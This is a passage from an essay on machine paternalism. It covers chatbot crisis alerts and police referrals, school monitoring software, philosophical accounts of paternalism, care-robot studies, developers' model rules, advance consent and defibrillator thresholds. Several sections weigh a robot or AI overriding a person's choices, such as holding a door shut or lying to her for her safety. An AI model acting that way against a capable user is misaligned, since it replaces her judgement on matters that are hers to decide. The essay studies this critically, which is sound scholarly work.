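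The trusted contact scheme has several protections against a false alarm. ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they decide to notify the contact, OpenAI shares no transcript and says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and that it would be good to check in. The user can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI admits that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

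Human review is a second test, and it can greatly increase the share of alarms that are true. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 per cent of the true alarms in the earlier example and dismiss 90 per cent of the false ones. About 1.37 million true alarms and 1.2 million false ones remain, so 53 per cent are true. But the reviewers wrongly dismiss another 340,000 people in crisis. The calculation assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the detector, which is doubtful when both work from the same text.

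At five minutes each, reviewing 13.7 million alarms a week would occupy about 28,500 people full time. OpenAI needs to review only a fraction of these for its trusted-contact scheme, because most users may never nominate a contact. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the setup might be difficult for someone already in crisis. The contact also has to accept an invitation before the scheme takes effect, so it mainly protects people who arrange it while they are well. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of failures in the alerts for teenagers.

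In the best-known missed case, a former student killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company's automated system had detected the killer's account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account and found no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. After the attack, it discovered that she had used a second account.

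The detector had worked, but the case fell short of the reviewers' threshold. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so staff can refer a case even if the user hasn't mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria. The change should catch more people like the killer, but it will probably also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts in the company's legal team make these judgements.

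Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often its referrals are right. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 and claims that they are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. For a service with 1.2 billion users, 200 referrals would be one for every six million users, so the threshold is evidently strict, but that doesn't show whether the right people were referred.

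One of the two news reports that OpenAI cited in support concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The police accused him of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child or jailed a man for things he would never have done. He was released after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200 referrals.

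A company's incentives may lead it to lower its threshold for reporting someone to the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the police, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Someone reported by mistake may never learn why the police came, and so is less likely to sue. If the company considers only harm to itself, it will give false alarms too little weight.

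### School monitoring and involuntary examination

Alerts from school software have already led to students being detained. Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. Lurye (2025) investigated the results for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

The public schools of Polk County, Florida, have more than 100,000 students. Over four years, the district's safety officers received nearly 500 alerts from the Gaggle software. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The software cannot order an evaluation, so people made the final decision in these cases.

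That is about one hospitalisation case for every seven alerts. The ratio happens to match the 1/7 threshold, but it measures how often officials acted, not how many of the 72 cases involved a student in real danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. If he is right, the calculation should include the harm of restraint even when the diagnosis is correct, which favours the higher threshold of 1/6.

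Better figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, because reporters obtained the data through a public records request. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One student said the program flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also flagged photography students' work as nudity and automatically deleted the pictures from their accounts before the students could show that the flag was wrong.

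Officials thought more than a third of the Lawrence alerts concerned something worth attention, a far better record than one in eight. But a problem can be worth attention without being a crisis. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if there were 60 and all fell within those ten months, they would make up at most 5 per cent of the alerts.

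Educators say the software has saved lives, and they may well be right. A student who writes on a school laptop at night about killing herself may have told nobody else. But the evidence consists of officials' own accounts of threats they detected, and detecting a threat does not necessarily prevent a death. Researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without the software to estimate how many lives it saves. The companies hold most of the data on false alerts, and the public can see such data only where schools keep their own records.

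Some school staff see value even in false alarms. According to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation in Vancouver, Washington, a counsellor there welcomed the chance to meet students she might not otherwise have known. If an alert leads only to a friendly conversation, a mistake may do almost no harm, and a low threshold for alerts makes sense.

However, some students are wrongly flagged more often than others. Gaggle flagged about one in ten of the Vancouver district's students in one year, but about one in four at its arts school. One girl there had to see the principal because she had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Students who write fiction probably produce more text that the software wrongly flags, so its specificity is likely to be lower for them than for their classmates.

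An alert also creates a record, which can do harm even if nobody acts on the alert. Newsday reported that journalists who requested records from the Vancouver schools inadvertently received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, with names and other details left in. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could have read them.

The most serious false alarm in Lurye's investigation involved a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

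Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the program was meant to find early warning signs before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way. The alert was reliable enough to justify a teacher questioning the girl, but it led to her spending a night in jail. The school may have had little choice, because a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a law sets the threshold for calling the police close to zero and leaves no time for a teacher to ask the girl what she meant.

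## Paternalism by machines

A reliable alarm is good evidence that someone is in danger, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may overrule her for her own good. The third premise relies partly on the claim that someone may. Philosophers have disputed this claim since the nineteenth century, mostly when discussing interference by governments or doctors.

The two versions of the case of the woman at the front door test this dispute. In one, she is deluded and is leaving to catch a train to her sister, who is dead. In the other, she is lucid but reckless, and would rather wait for her friend in the station's heated waiting room than lie awake in bed.

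### Mill's bridge

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that is certainly unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

If harm is possible but not certain, however, Mill holds that only the man himself can judge whether his reasons for crossing are worth the risk, so other people may warn him but not stop him. He makes exceptions for children and for anyone who is "delirious, or in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting fully.

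There are two reasons for holding someone back. He may lack a fact that nobody has time to give him, or he may be unable to use the facts he has. Only the second applies to the deluded woman, because the robot has told her about the cold and she has agreed that it is freezing. Mill's exception covers her almost explicitly. The lucid woman has also had a warning, and walking in the frost with a fever is dangerous but not certain to injure her, so on Mill's view the robot must open the door.

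Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) treats Mill's bridge example as a case of hypothetical consent, since the man would agree to being stopped if he knew the bridge was unsafe. Grill points out that applying the same reasoning whenever someone fails to foresee all the consequences of an act would permit far more interference than Mill could have accepted. This worry is more pressing with machines, because a robot that can calculate more consequences than its owner will nearly always find one she has overlooked. But the robot can also tell her about that consequence, and then her ignorance is no longer a reason to stop her.

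### Soft and hard paternalism

The three-part definition of paternalism given earlier comes from the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. He prefers a definition that leaves open whether paternalism is wrong, so that people who disagree about holding the door can still agree on what to call it. If her good is the only reason for holding the door, doing so is paternalistic in both versions of the case.

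The word "only" in Dworkin's third condition is hard to apply to machines. The condition concerns what the one who interferes believes, and a robot may have no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so we have to ask why its designers and operator made it hold doors. If they wanted both to protect her and to avoid a lawsuit, they did not act only for her welfare. Grill describes a way to avoid this problem by applying the word "paternalistic" to reasons instead of acts. Each reason for holding the door is then judged separately, and the operator cannot use a weak concern for her welfare to hide a strong concern for its own money.

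The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if it is not voluntary enough to count as her own. They may also interfere temporarily to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Voluntariness comes in degrees and depends on how much a person knows, how well she reasons, how calm she is, and how free she is from pressure and inner compulsion.

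A soft paternalist can let the robot stop the deluded woman if the force is proportionate. The robot may delay the lucid woman, but only while it finds out what she knows and intends. Once she has explained about the waiting room, it has no further grounds for delay. A designer could easily abuse the permission to enquire by building a robot that keeps asking questions so that it never has to open the door.

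It is also hard to decide how voluntary a choice must be. Grill explains that the standard can be the same for every decision, or it can rise with the stakes, so that giving up one's life requires a more voluntary choice than giving blood. The rising standard is attractive because a mistake about a freezing street does more harm than a mistake about supper. But it can rise so high that nobody could be sure a person had met it. Soft paternalism, which is meant to respect voluntary choices, would then forbid the same choices as hard paternalism. Grill also objects to inferring that a choice is involuntary merely from how badly it may turn out. A robot would make this mistake if it treated going out with a fever of 39.2 °C as proof of confusion.

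Dworkin draws a second distinction, between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist would restrain both. The deluded woman resembles the man who expects to float, because walking to the station will not bring her to her sister, who is dead. The lucid woman wants a warm room and her friend's company, and her plan will probably get her both. To justify stopping her, the robot's designers would have to hold that she is wrong to want those things more than a night in bed.

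Some philosophers accept hard paternalism. Thaddeus Mason Pope defended it in his doctoral dissertation for cases that meet certain conditions. Its main attraction is that a tiny interference sometimes prevents an enormous loss. Grill gives the example of forcing someone to take a step back from the edge of a cliff, and finds it incredible that liberty always outweighs survival in such cases. He adds that the person may be fairly well informed and rational, and merely inattentive. A hard paternalist could say that keeping the lucid woman indoors until six would give her four dull hours but might save her life.

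She loses more than that, because she also spends those hours locked in her own house by a household robot. Dworkin notes that some people believe a person's good includes making her own decisions. If so, a doctor cannot establish from her temperature alone the next morning that she is better off. Grill thinks the most promising case against paternalism is practical. People who interfere for others' good are often selfish, corrupt or incompetent, especially in institutions, and a general permission to interfere may do more harm than good. A robot is never tired or spiteful, but the company that operates it may be careless or greedy, and a bad rule would take effect in every house the company serves.

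### Replacing someone's judgement

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. For Shiffrin, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or action for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, because she considers her own superior. She need not be trying to benefit the other person. For Quong, paternalism is an attempt to benefit someone that rests on a negative judgement of her ability to manage the matter herself. He objects that it treats her as less than a free and equal adult.

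On either view, holding the door shut wrongs the lucid woman even if she sleeps well and wakes up cured. The deluded woman has less to complain about, because the negative judgement about her is true and she has little judgement of her own for the robot to replace. She may still have some complaint. Grill observes that a person can reasonably resent outsiders who interfere when she is confused or mistaken, simply because she wants to be left alone. An impulsive act can also fit the life she has chosen. If she has gone out at odd hours since she was twenty, a night walk is more in character for her than for a neighbour who never goes out after supper.

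Grill doubts that the insult explains much. If good intentions add an insult to the interference, then stopping someone on a whim would be better than stopping her for her own sake, which seems backwards. It also isn't always insulting to think oneself more capable than someone else. He imagines a hiker who has failed to give up smoking, and a friend who throws the cigarettes into a stream because she really is better able to get rid of them.

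A machine complicates the matter because it doesn't look down on the person it overrides. The designer made any negative judgement, perhaps years earlier, about everyone whose readings would resemble hers. That judgement is less personal than a neighbour's contempt, but it is harder for her to dispute because the designer has never heard of her.

### What older people told researchers

Arguments about paternalism tend to rely on philosophers' intuitions, but a European project called ACCOMPANY consulted the intended users of its robot, a Care-O-bot adapted as a home companion. These were older people who needed some support but had no significant cognitive impairment. The project's ethical framework normally put autonomy ahead of safety, unless the likely harm was grave.

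In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They report results from the nine groups of older people, which had 55 participants. The other groups were made up of carers. Participants discussed four invented people. Marie resists the exercise her robot encourages, Frank resists going online to meet people, Nina is rude to her robot, and Louis likes to gamble online and does not want his robot to tell anyone when he falls. Draper and Sorell separately analysed a sample of the transcripts and agreed on themes, which the team then checked against the remaining transcripts in the original languages.

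The participants gave great weight to each person's wishes, but they were comfortable with persuasion. Many thought it acceptable to put some pressure on Frank to try an online fishing forum. One French participant suggested opening it on his robot and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. Some thought Louis's gambling money was his to lose, while others feared he would end up unable to pay his bills.

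Participants gave safety the most weight when the man fell. They thought he was entitled to try to get up by himself, but they disliked the idea that he could tell the robot never to call for help, even when he could not get up. They disagreed about how serious the danger had to be before the robot should disregard his wishes.

Some participants felt that anyone who accepts the robot as an aid to recovery ought to cooperate with it in return. Draper and colleagues have some sympathy with this, but they apply the rules of healthcare, under which a patient can withdraw consent. The provider may take the robot away from someone who won't cooperate, but may not use it to compel her.

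These results support a limited form of override. The participants would let a robot call for help against a person's wishes, which is less restrictive than locking the person in, and none of the four scenarios involved a robot that blocked anyone's way. They also noticed that all four people in the scenarios were of sound mind, and some gave this as a reason for respecting their choices. So the study applies mainly to the lucid woman. It would support letting her go and ringing for help if she collapsed on the path, but it shows little about what the participants would want for a deluded woman. Nine discussion groups also cannot establish how common an opinion is, and Draper and Sorell were analysing reactions to values they had proposed themselves.

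### Emma's drink and Jack's junk food

*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) describes a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, about two patients who depend on a care robot and order things that are plainly bad for them. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, can no longer fetch things or cook. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has paralysed his right side. He orders junk food, although his doctor has recommended a healthy diet. Respondents said how often the robot should obey, from never to always, first if the patient owned it and then if someone else did.

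There were 325 responses. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that a robot should obey at least some of the time if it belonged to the patient, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Among those who wanted the patient's own robot to always obey, almost half wanted a robot owned by someone else to never obey. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. This is consistent with their other answers, since the half who thought it should matter could account for the whole shift.

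Robohub does not explain who the respondents were or how the pollsters found them. People who answer polls about robot ethics may differ a lot from people who need help to eat, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. The comparison between owners is more reliable than the totals because the same people answered both questions. The category "at least some of the time" also groups people who would allow Emma a glass on Sundays with people who would let her drink all day.

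The poll didn't cover how voluntary these orders are, which is what matters most to a soft paternalist. Jack may order chips simply because he likes them. Emma may order whisky because of a craving she desperately wants to be rid of, or because she has thought it over and prefers whisky to a few more years of life.

Ownership is a plausible reason for a robot to refuse an order, but a weak one for overriding a person. A hospital may reasonably refuse to let its equipment be used to supply an alcoholic, even though Emma, unlike a man who can walk to the fridge, would then go without. But this does not imply that the hospital's robot may take a glass out of her hand. Similarly, owning the robot in the hallway does not give someone authority over the front door or the woman who wants to go through it.

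### Whether a robot may do what a neighbour may

Many people would find a neighbour meeting the woman on the path and taking her arm less disturbing than a robot holding the door. Ho offers a reason for this reaction in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*. He argues against the claim that humans and robots in the same situation have the same moral reasons for and against an act. He assumes the robots can follow moral rules but have no feelings or consciousness and are not persons.

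Ho's argument starts from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that people normally regard one another as participants in relationships. On this view, they expect goodwill even from strangers, and feel grateful when they receive it and resentful when they don't. Ho infers that these relationships give people reasons to act. If Jane falls on the stairs and Charlie, a stranger, walks past, she can fairly resent him. If he stops and she waves him away, he still has some reason to ask again. Ho calls this a "human-relative reason" and argues that every human being has it by default, though other considerations can outweigh it, while a robot without a will or feelings doesn't have it.

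Ho then imagines Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain and has decided to kill himself. In one version a robot stops him, and in the other Rachel, a passer-by, tries to talk him out of it, fails, and stops him. Even if both interventions are justified, Ho finds the robot's more awful. Rachel acts out of care, and if Tom resents her, she can tell him that she meant no disrespect, and he may forgive her. When the robot stops him, he has no one to be angry at. Ho concludes that a human is more likely than a robot to be justified in the same paternalistic act, and that sometimes the act is permissible only for the human.

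It is possible to work out when that would happen. Let *r* be the weight of the reasons for stopping Tom that Rachel and the robot share, *a* the weight of his autonomy, and *h* the weight of Rachel's extra reason. She may stop him and the robot may not only if

*r* < *a* < *r* + *h*.

If *r* is greater than *a*, both may stop him, and if *a* is greater than *r* + *h*, neither may. Ho gives no way of measuring *h*. Since even a passing stranger has it, *h* is presumably small, and the two verdicts would differ only in close cases.

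One reply is that people who need help care about the outcome. A woman whom a robot has saved from freezing may be glad to be alive, whether or not the robot felt concern for her. Ho agrees that robot paternalism can be more justifiable than human paternalism when the robot is more capable or the task is dangerous, but says that these advantages depend on the situation, while the human-relative reason is generally available to people. That may be enough to refute the claim that humans and robots always have the same reasons, but it helps little when no person is available to step in instead of the robot.

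The reply is limited because people care about the outcomes they have chosen. Tom wanted to die, and the lucid woman wants to meet her friend. A good outcome helps to justify an override only if the person would want that outcome when thinking clearly. That may be true of the deluded woman, but a good outcome does not help to justify stopping the lucid one.

Ho's example also persuades only readers who share his reaction to it. Someone in Tom's position might prefer an impersonal obstacle, such as a high railing on a bridge, to a stranger who has decided she knows better. On Quong's view, Rachel's kindness does not cancel her low opinion of Tom's judgement.

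One might object that the robot merely carries out the good intentions of the people who deployed it, and Ho agrees that any gratitude or resentment should go to them. But he compares them to a father who gives his daughter reason to feel unloved by buying an excellent robot to bring her up. The comparison applies less well to overnight monitoring that no relative could do, but it does count against a robot that deals with the woman by itself when it could have called her daughter, who would have answered.

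### Nudges

A gentler robot might avoid much of this dispute. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly altering their incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin consider robots that would nudge people by tilting their heads, crossing their arms or asking someone to stop. They expect a robot to have more influence than a phone app because it shares a room with its user and can touch her. In the front-door case, the robot could put the kettle on and move a chair to the window, where she could stay warm while watching for her visitor.

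Borenstein and Arkin compare the "opt out" and "no way out" designs described earlier with an "opt in" design, under which the robot nudges users only in ways they have selected. They consider "opt in" the most in keeping with autonomy. "Opt out" takes advantage of most people's habit of leaving settings alone. Borenstein and Arkin warn that "opt out" may make users feel controlled by the technology, and that "no way out" would make this feeling worse.

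They are mainly interested in robots that nudge people to treat others better, for instance by tapping a parent on the shoulder when a child has spent too long alone with the television. They do not count this as paternalism, since someone other than the person nudged benefits, and they leave open whether it is acceptable. Ho would object if the robot expressed blame. He thinks a robot that blames people is always meddling, because it has no relationship with them that their behaviour could damage. A participant in one of the British focus groups similarly complained that a robot that insisted on "please" before bringing a cup of tea would be infantilising.

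Nudges can become harsher by degrees, and Grill sees no clear line between making an option harder to take and preventing it. A door that opens ten seconds after the order gives the woman time to think, but a four-hour delay effectively locks her in. Deception also goes beyond a nudge. If the robot told the deluded woman that her sister had rung to postpone, she might go happily back to bed. This may be kinder than a struggle at the door, but Dworkin lists both lying and bodily compulsion among the clear cases of interference, so the lie needs a justification too. The lucid woman would have a further grievance, since she cannot protest against interference she doesn't know about.

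### What developers' rules permit

The companies that make the leading language models have published rules for them that generally favour the user's choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, but it also contains rules for minimising harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. They are to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The rules leave some room for protection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from an earlier version that the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

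Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy, which is close to Mill's position. A firmer rule, quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*, instructs Claude to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life. Anthropic ranks not undermining human oversight of AI above the model's own ethical judgement.

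A household robot that ran on such a model and followed these rules would warn the lucid woman and then probably open the door. The deluded woman is harder to help this way, because the rules suit a conversation with someone who can act on what she reads. An ambulance number is useful only if she can see that she needs an ambulance, and she thinks she needs a train.

A rule that favours human autonomy also does not necessarily favour the woman's. OpenAI's chain of command ranks developers above users, so a care company could instruct the robot to keep the door shut at night. If this broke none of OpenAI's rules, the instruction would normally prevail over her order to open the door. Her best objection may be that she never agreed to the arrangement, but the company could respond by producing a form she signed in the spring.

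## Consent given in advance

Suppose the woman at the front door signed the care company's form nine months before the January night. The form permits the robot to take "reasonable steps" to keep her safe at home. This is advance consent, which is permission for a later intervention, when the person may be unable to agree or may object. Whether her consent covers keeping the door shut depends on how she came to sign the form, what she took "reasonable steps" to mean, and whether saying "open this door" cancels it.

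### What makes consent valid

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) adds two conditions to the three given earlier (capacity, understanding and voluntariness). Consent must have a definite scope, and the person must be able to withdraw it. The April form could fail any of these conditions.

She needed capacity when she signed, and probably had it. But if the company never told her that the robot could hold a door shut, or how often it would do so by mistake, she lacked important information. If her daughter told her to sign or move into a care home, her choice may not have been voluntary.

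It also matters who asked for her consent. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that information is enough to protect people from the influence of social robots, which imitate human expressions and gestures. They cite one robot that got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script suited to their culture, and another that led people to take a wrong turn in an evacuation exercise. People may respond this way even when they know how a robot works, so the robot that will enforce the form shouldn't be the one that gets her to sign it.

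Consent is also different from preference. A patient can dread an examination and consent to it, or long for a vaccination and not yet have agreed to one. A nurse who vaccinates her in her sleep gives her what she wants and still wrongs her. Nor does a benefit amount to consent, since a surgeon can wrong a patient by an operation that cures her. So even if the robot correctly predicts that she would be glad to have stayed in, it does not have her permission. (Predicting the wishes of people who cannot state them comes under "Consent inferred for someone who cannot give it".)

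### Agreeing to a judgement nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin discuss consent to the use of personal data. In one of their examples, a voice actor lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also imitate him making political endorsements or giving financial advice, and he could not have considered every such use when he agreed. They argue that consent also loses validity as a system changes. The woman has a similar problem if the robot's program treated only fever and disorientation as signs of delirium in April, but a November update added unusual hours.

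People do consent to judgements they cannot foresee. A patient may let a surgeon decide during an operation whether to remove her appendix. She knows roughly what the surgeon might do, even though she doesn't know what the surgeon will find. The woman could also agree to let the robot hold the door for ten minutes while it rings her daughter, without knowing what will prompt it. Agreeing to whatever the robot considers reasonable is much riskier, because it might then sedate her. A limit on what the robot may do protects her better than a long description of how it reaches a diagnosis. An update that changes the diagnosis is still a good reason to ask her again.

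### The implanted defibrillator

Hundreds of thousands of people already have an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, a small device usually placed under the skin of the chest. It monitors the heart and can give it an electric shock without the person's approval at that moment. It mainly treats ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Both start in the heart's lower chambers.

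The device first measures how fast the heart is beating and how long the fast rhythm lasts. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024), modern devices also use evidence such as whether the upper and lower chambers are beating independently, how regular the beats are, how suddenly the rhythm began and the shape of the electrical signal. If the program classifies the rhythm as dangerous, the device delivers either a shock or a burst of rapid pacing, which is painless and can interrupt a tachycardia.

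Asking first would be pointless in fibrillation, because the patient loses consciousness within seconds, but in ventricular tachycardia she may be awake and feeling fairly well. The device can also treat a rhythm that isn't dangerous. It may mistake a fast rhythm from the upper chambers for one from the lower, count parts of a single heartbeat as separate beats, or pick up electrical noise from a broken lead.

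In 2012, a trial called MADIT-RIT tested whether doctors had set these devices to act too readily. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the results. "Therapy" in the table means pacing or a shock.

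| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| At 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds (2.5 at 250 or more) |
| Patients with a false therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients with a false shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Patients with a correct therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
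| Deaths from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Raising the threshold cut false therapies by about four-fifths. Nearly all of the reduction was in pacing, and the differences in false shocks were small enough to be due to chance. Correct therapies also fell by more than half, yet patients fainted no more often. Evidently, many of the rhythms treated correctly at the conventional setting would have stopped by themselves.

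The fall in deaths is harder to interpret. About 34 patients died under the conventional setting and 16 under the high-rate one, and the smaller fall in the delayed group was not statistically significant. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating and suggested that the pacing itself might do harm. But Leong and colleagues cite a later analysis of five trials, including MADIT-RIT, in which neither false shocks nor false pacing was independently associated with death. They also report that combined analyses of trials of longer detection times found lower mortality and no increase in fainting. Good evidence therefore supports the safety of waiting longer for patients like these, but it is less certain why fewer of them died.

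The trial also shows a gap in the patients' consent. They had agreed to a defibrillator, but few patients know whether theirs will act at 170 beats per minute or 200, or after one second or twelve. With the conventional settings, the device treated one patient in five for a danger that did not exist. Patients can hardly choose the settings themselves, but they can understand how often each option would treat them wrongly.

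A threshold can also be too high. Leong and colleagues describe a series of cases in which working defibrillators failed to treat fibrillation, in 90 per cent of them because the rhythm did not meet the programmed criteria. (The general trade-off comes under "How reliable a diagnosis must be before a machine acts on it".)

### How often defibrillators shock wrongly now

False shocks have become less common, but the rate depends heavily on the device and the patient. In *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 patients who received a device at a Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.3 years, 12.1 per cent had a correct shock and 2.7 per cent had a false one. Of the 426 patients who had any shock, 82 (about one in five) had at least one false shock. Both kinds of shock were rarer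 among patients who received their device after 2015, when new programming guidelines appeared.

Leong and colleagues give higher average rates of false shocks across several studies, at 1.73 per cent a year for devices with a lead through a vein and 2.6 per cent for those with a lead under the skin. A newer type has its lead behind the breastbone, outside the heart and veins. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026) reports that 7.1 per cent of patients with this type had a false shock within a year, down from 9.8 per cent in an earlier trial. Children have done worse. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026), a 14-year study, found that 22 per cent had a false shock, although these became much rarer after doctors raised the thresholds.

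Leong and colleagues say false shocks cause significant psychological harm, and that some patients refuse a defibrillator or have its treatments turned off because of the risk. *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation* (2026), a two-year study in which 8 per cent of patients received a false therapy, however, found no long-term effect on distress. A shock can leave a few patients terrified even if average distress does not change, so a patient deciding on a device needs to hear about both findings.

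### Cancelling a shock and switching the device off

A conscious patient could help to correct the machine. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) proposes a phone or watch app that would warn of a coming shock and let the patient cancel it with a button. If she had collapsed, she wouldn't press it, and the device would treat her. Wearable defibrillators already let patients cancel a shock by pressing two buttons at once. In the terms used earlier, a shock from a wearable device is overridable while the patient is conscious, whereas one from an ordinary implant is final.

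Noordman and colleagues note that a bystander might press the button when the patient needs the shock. They suggest that above a certain heart rate the device could treat her even if she tries to prevent it. The button works as a test because a patient who can press it is conscious, and consciousness is strong evidence that her blood is still circulating. A button would be useless as a test at the front door, because a delirious woman can press it as easily as a lucid one.

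The patient can also withdraw her consent to the device altogether. Guidance from an English health authority, BNSSG ICB's *Deactivation of an implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, states that a patient has a legal and ethical right to request its withdrawal, even though it is a life-sustaining treatment. If she lacks capacity, clinicians must act in her best interests. The Heart Rhythm Society's *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (2010), which the society reaffirmed in 2023, guides American clinicians through such requests.

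To use her right to withdraw, she needs a clinician to reprogram the device, and she needs to learn of that right while she is still well enough to ask. Shocks can be especially cruel to someone dying of another disease. According to *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, more than a third of hospital patients with a defibrillator have a fast ventricular rhythm in their last hour of life. Guidelines call for doctors to discuss deactivation before implanting the device, but doctors don't routinely do so. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study of patients who had died, in which only 35 per cent had discussed deactivation, 42 per cent had had the device deactivated, and 9 per cent had received shocks in their last month. If the first two percentages refer to the same patients, some had the device switched off without ever discussing it.

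### Stimulators that respond to the brain

A closed-loop brain stimulator records electrical activity in the brain and adjusts its own stimulation in response, without waiting for the patient or a doctor. A defibrillator acts on the heart and leaves the patient's mind free to object, but the stimulator acts on the brain, which she needs in order to object.

As of 2026, these devices have two main approved uses. In 2013, American regulators approved NeuroPace's RNS System for adults with epilepsy whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain and persist despite medication. It detects patterns that may precede a seizure and responds, often hundreds of times a day, with brief pulses that patients usually can't feel. In 2025, the regulators approved Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which raises or lowers the current in response to changes in a brain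 rhythm linked to stiffness and slowness. Closed-loop stimulation for depression is still experimental.

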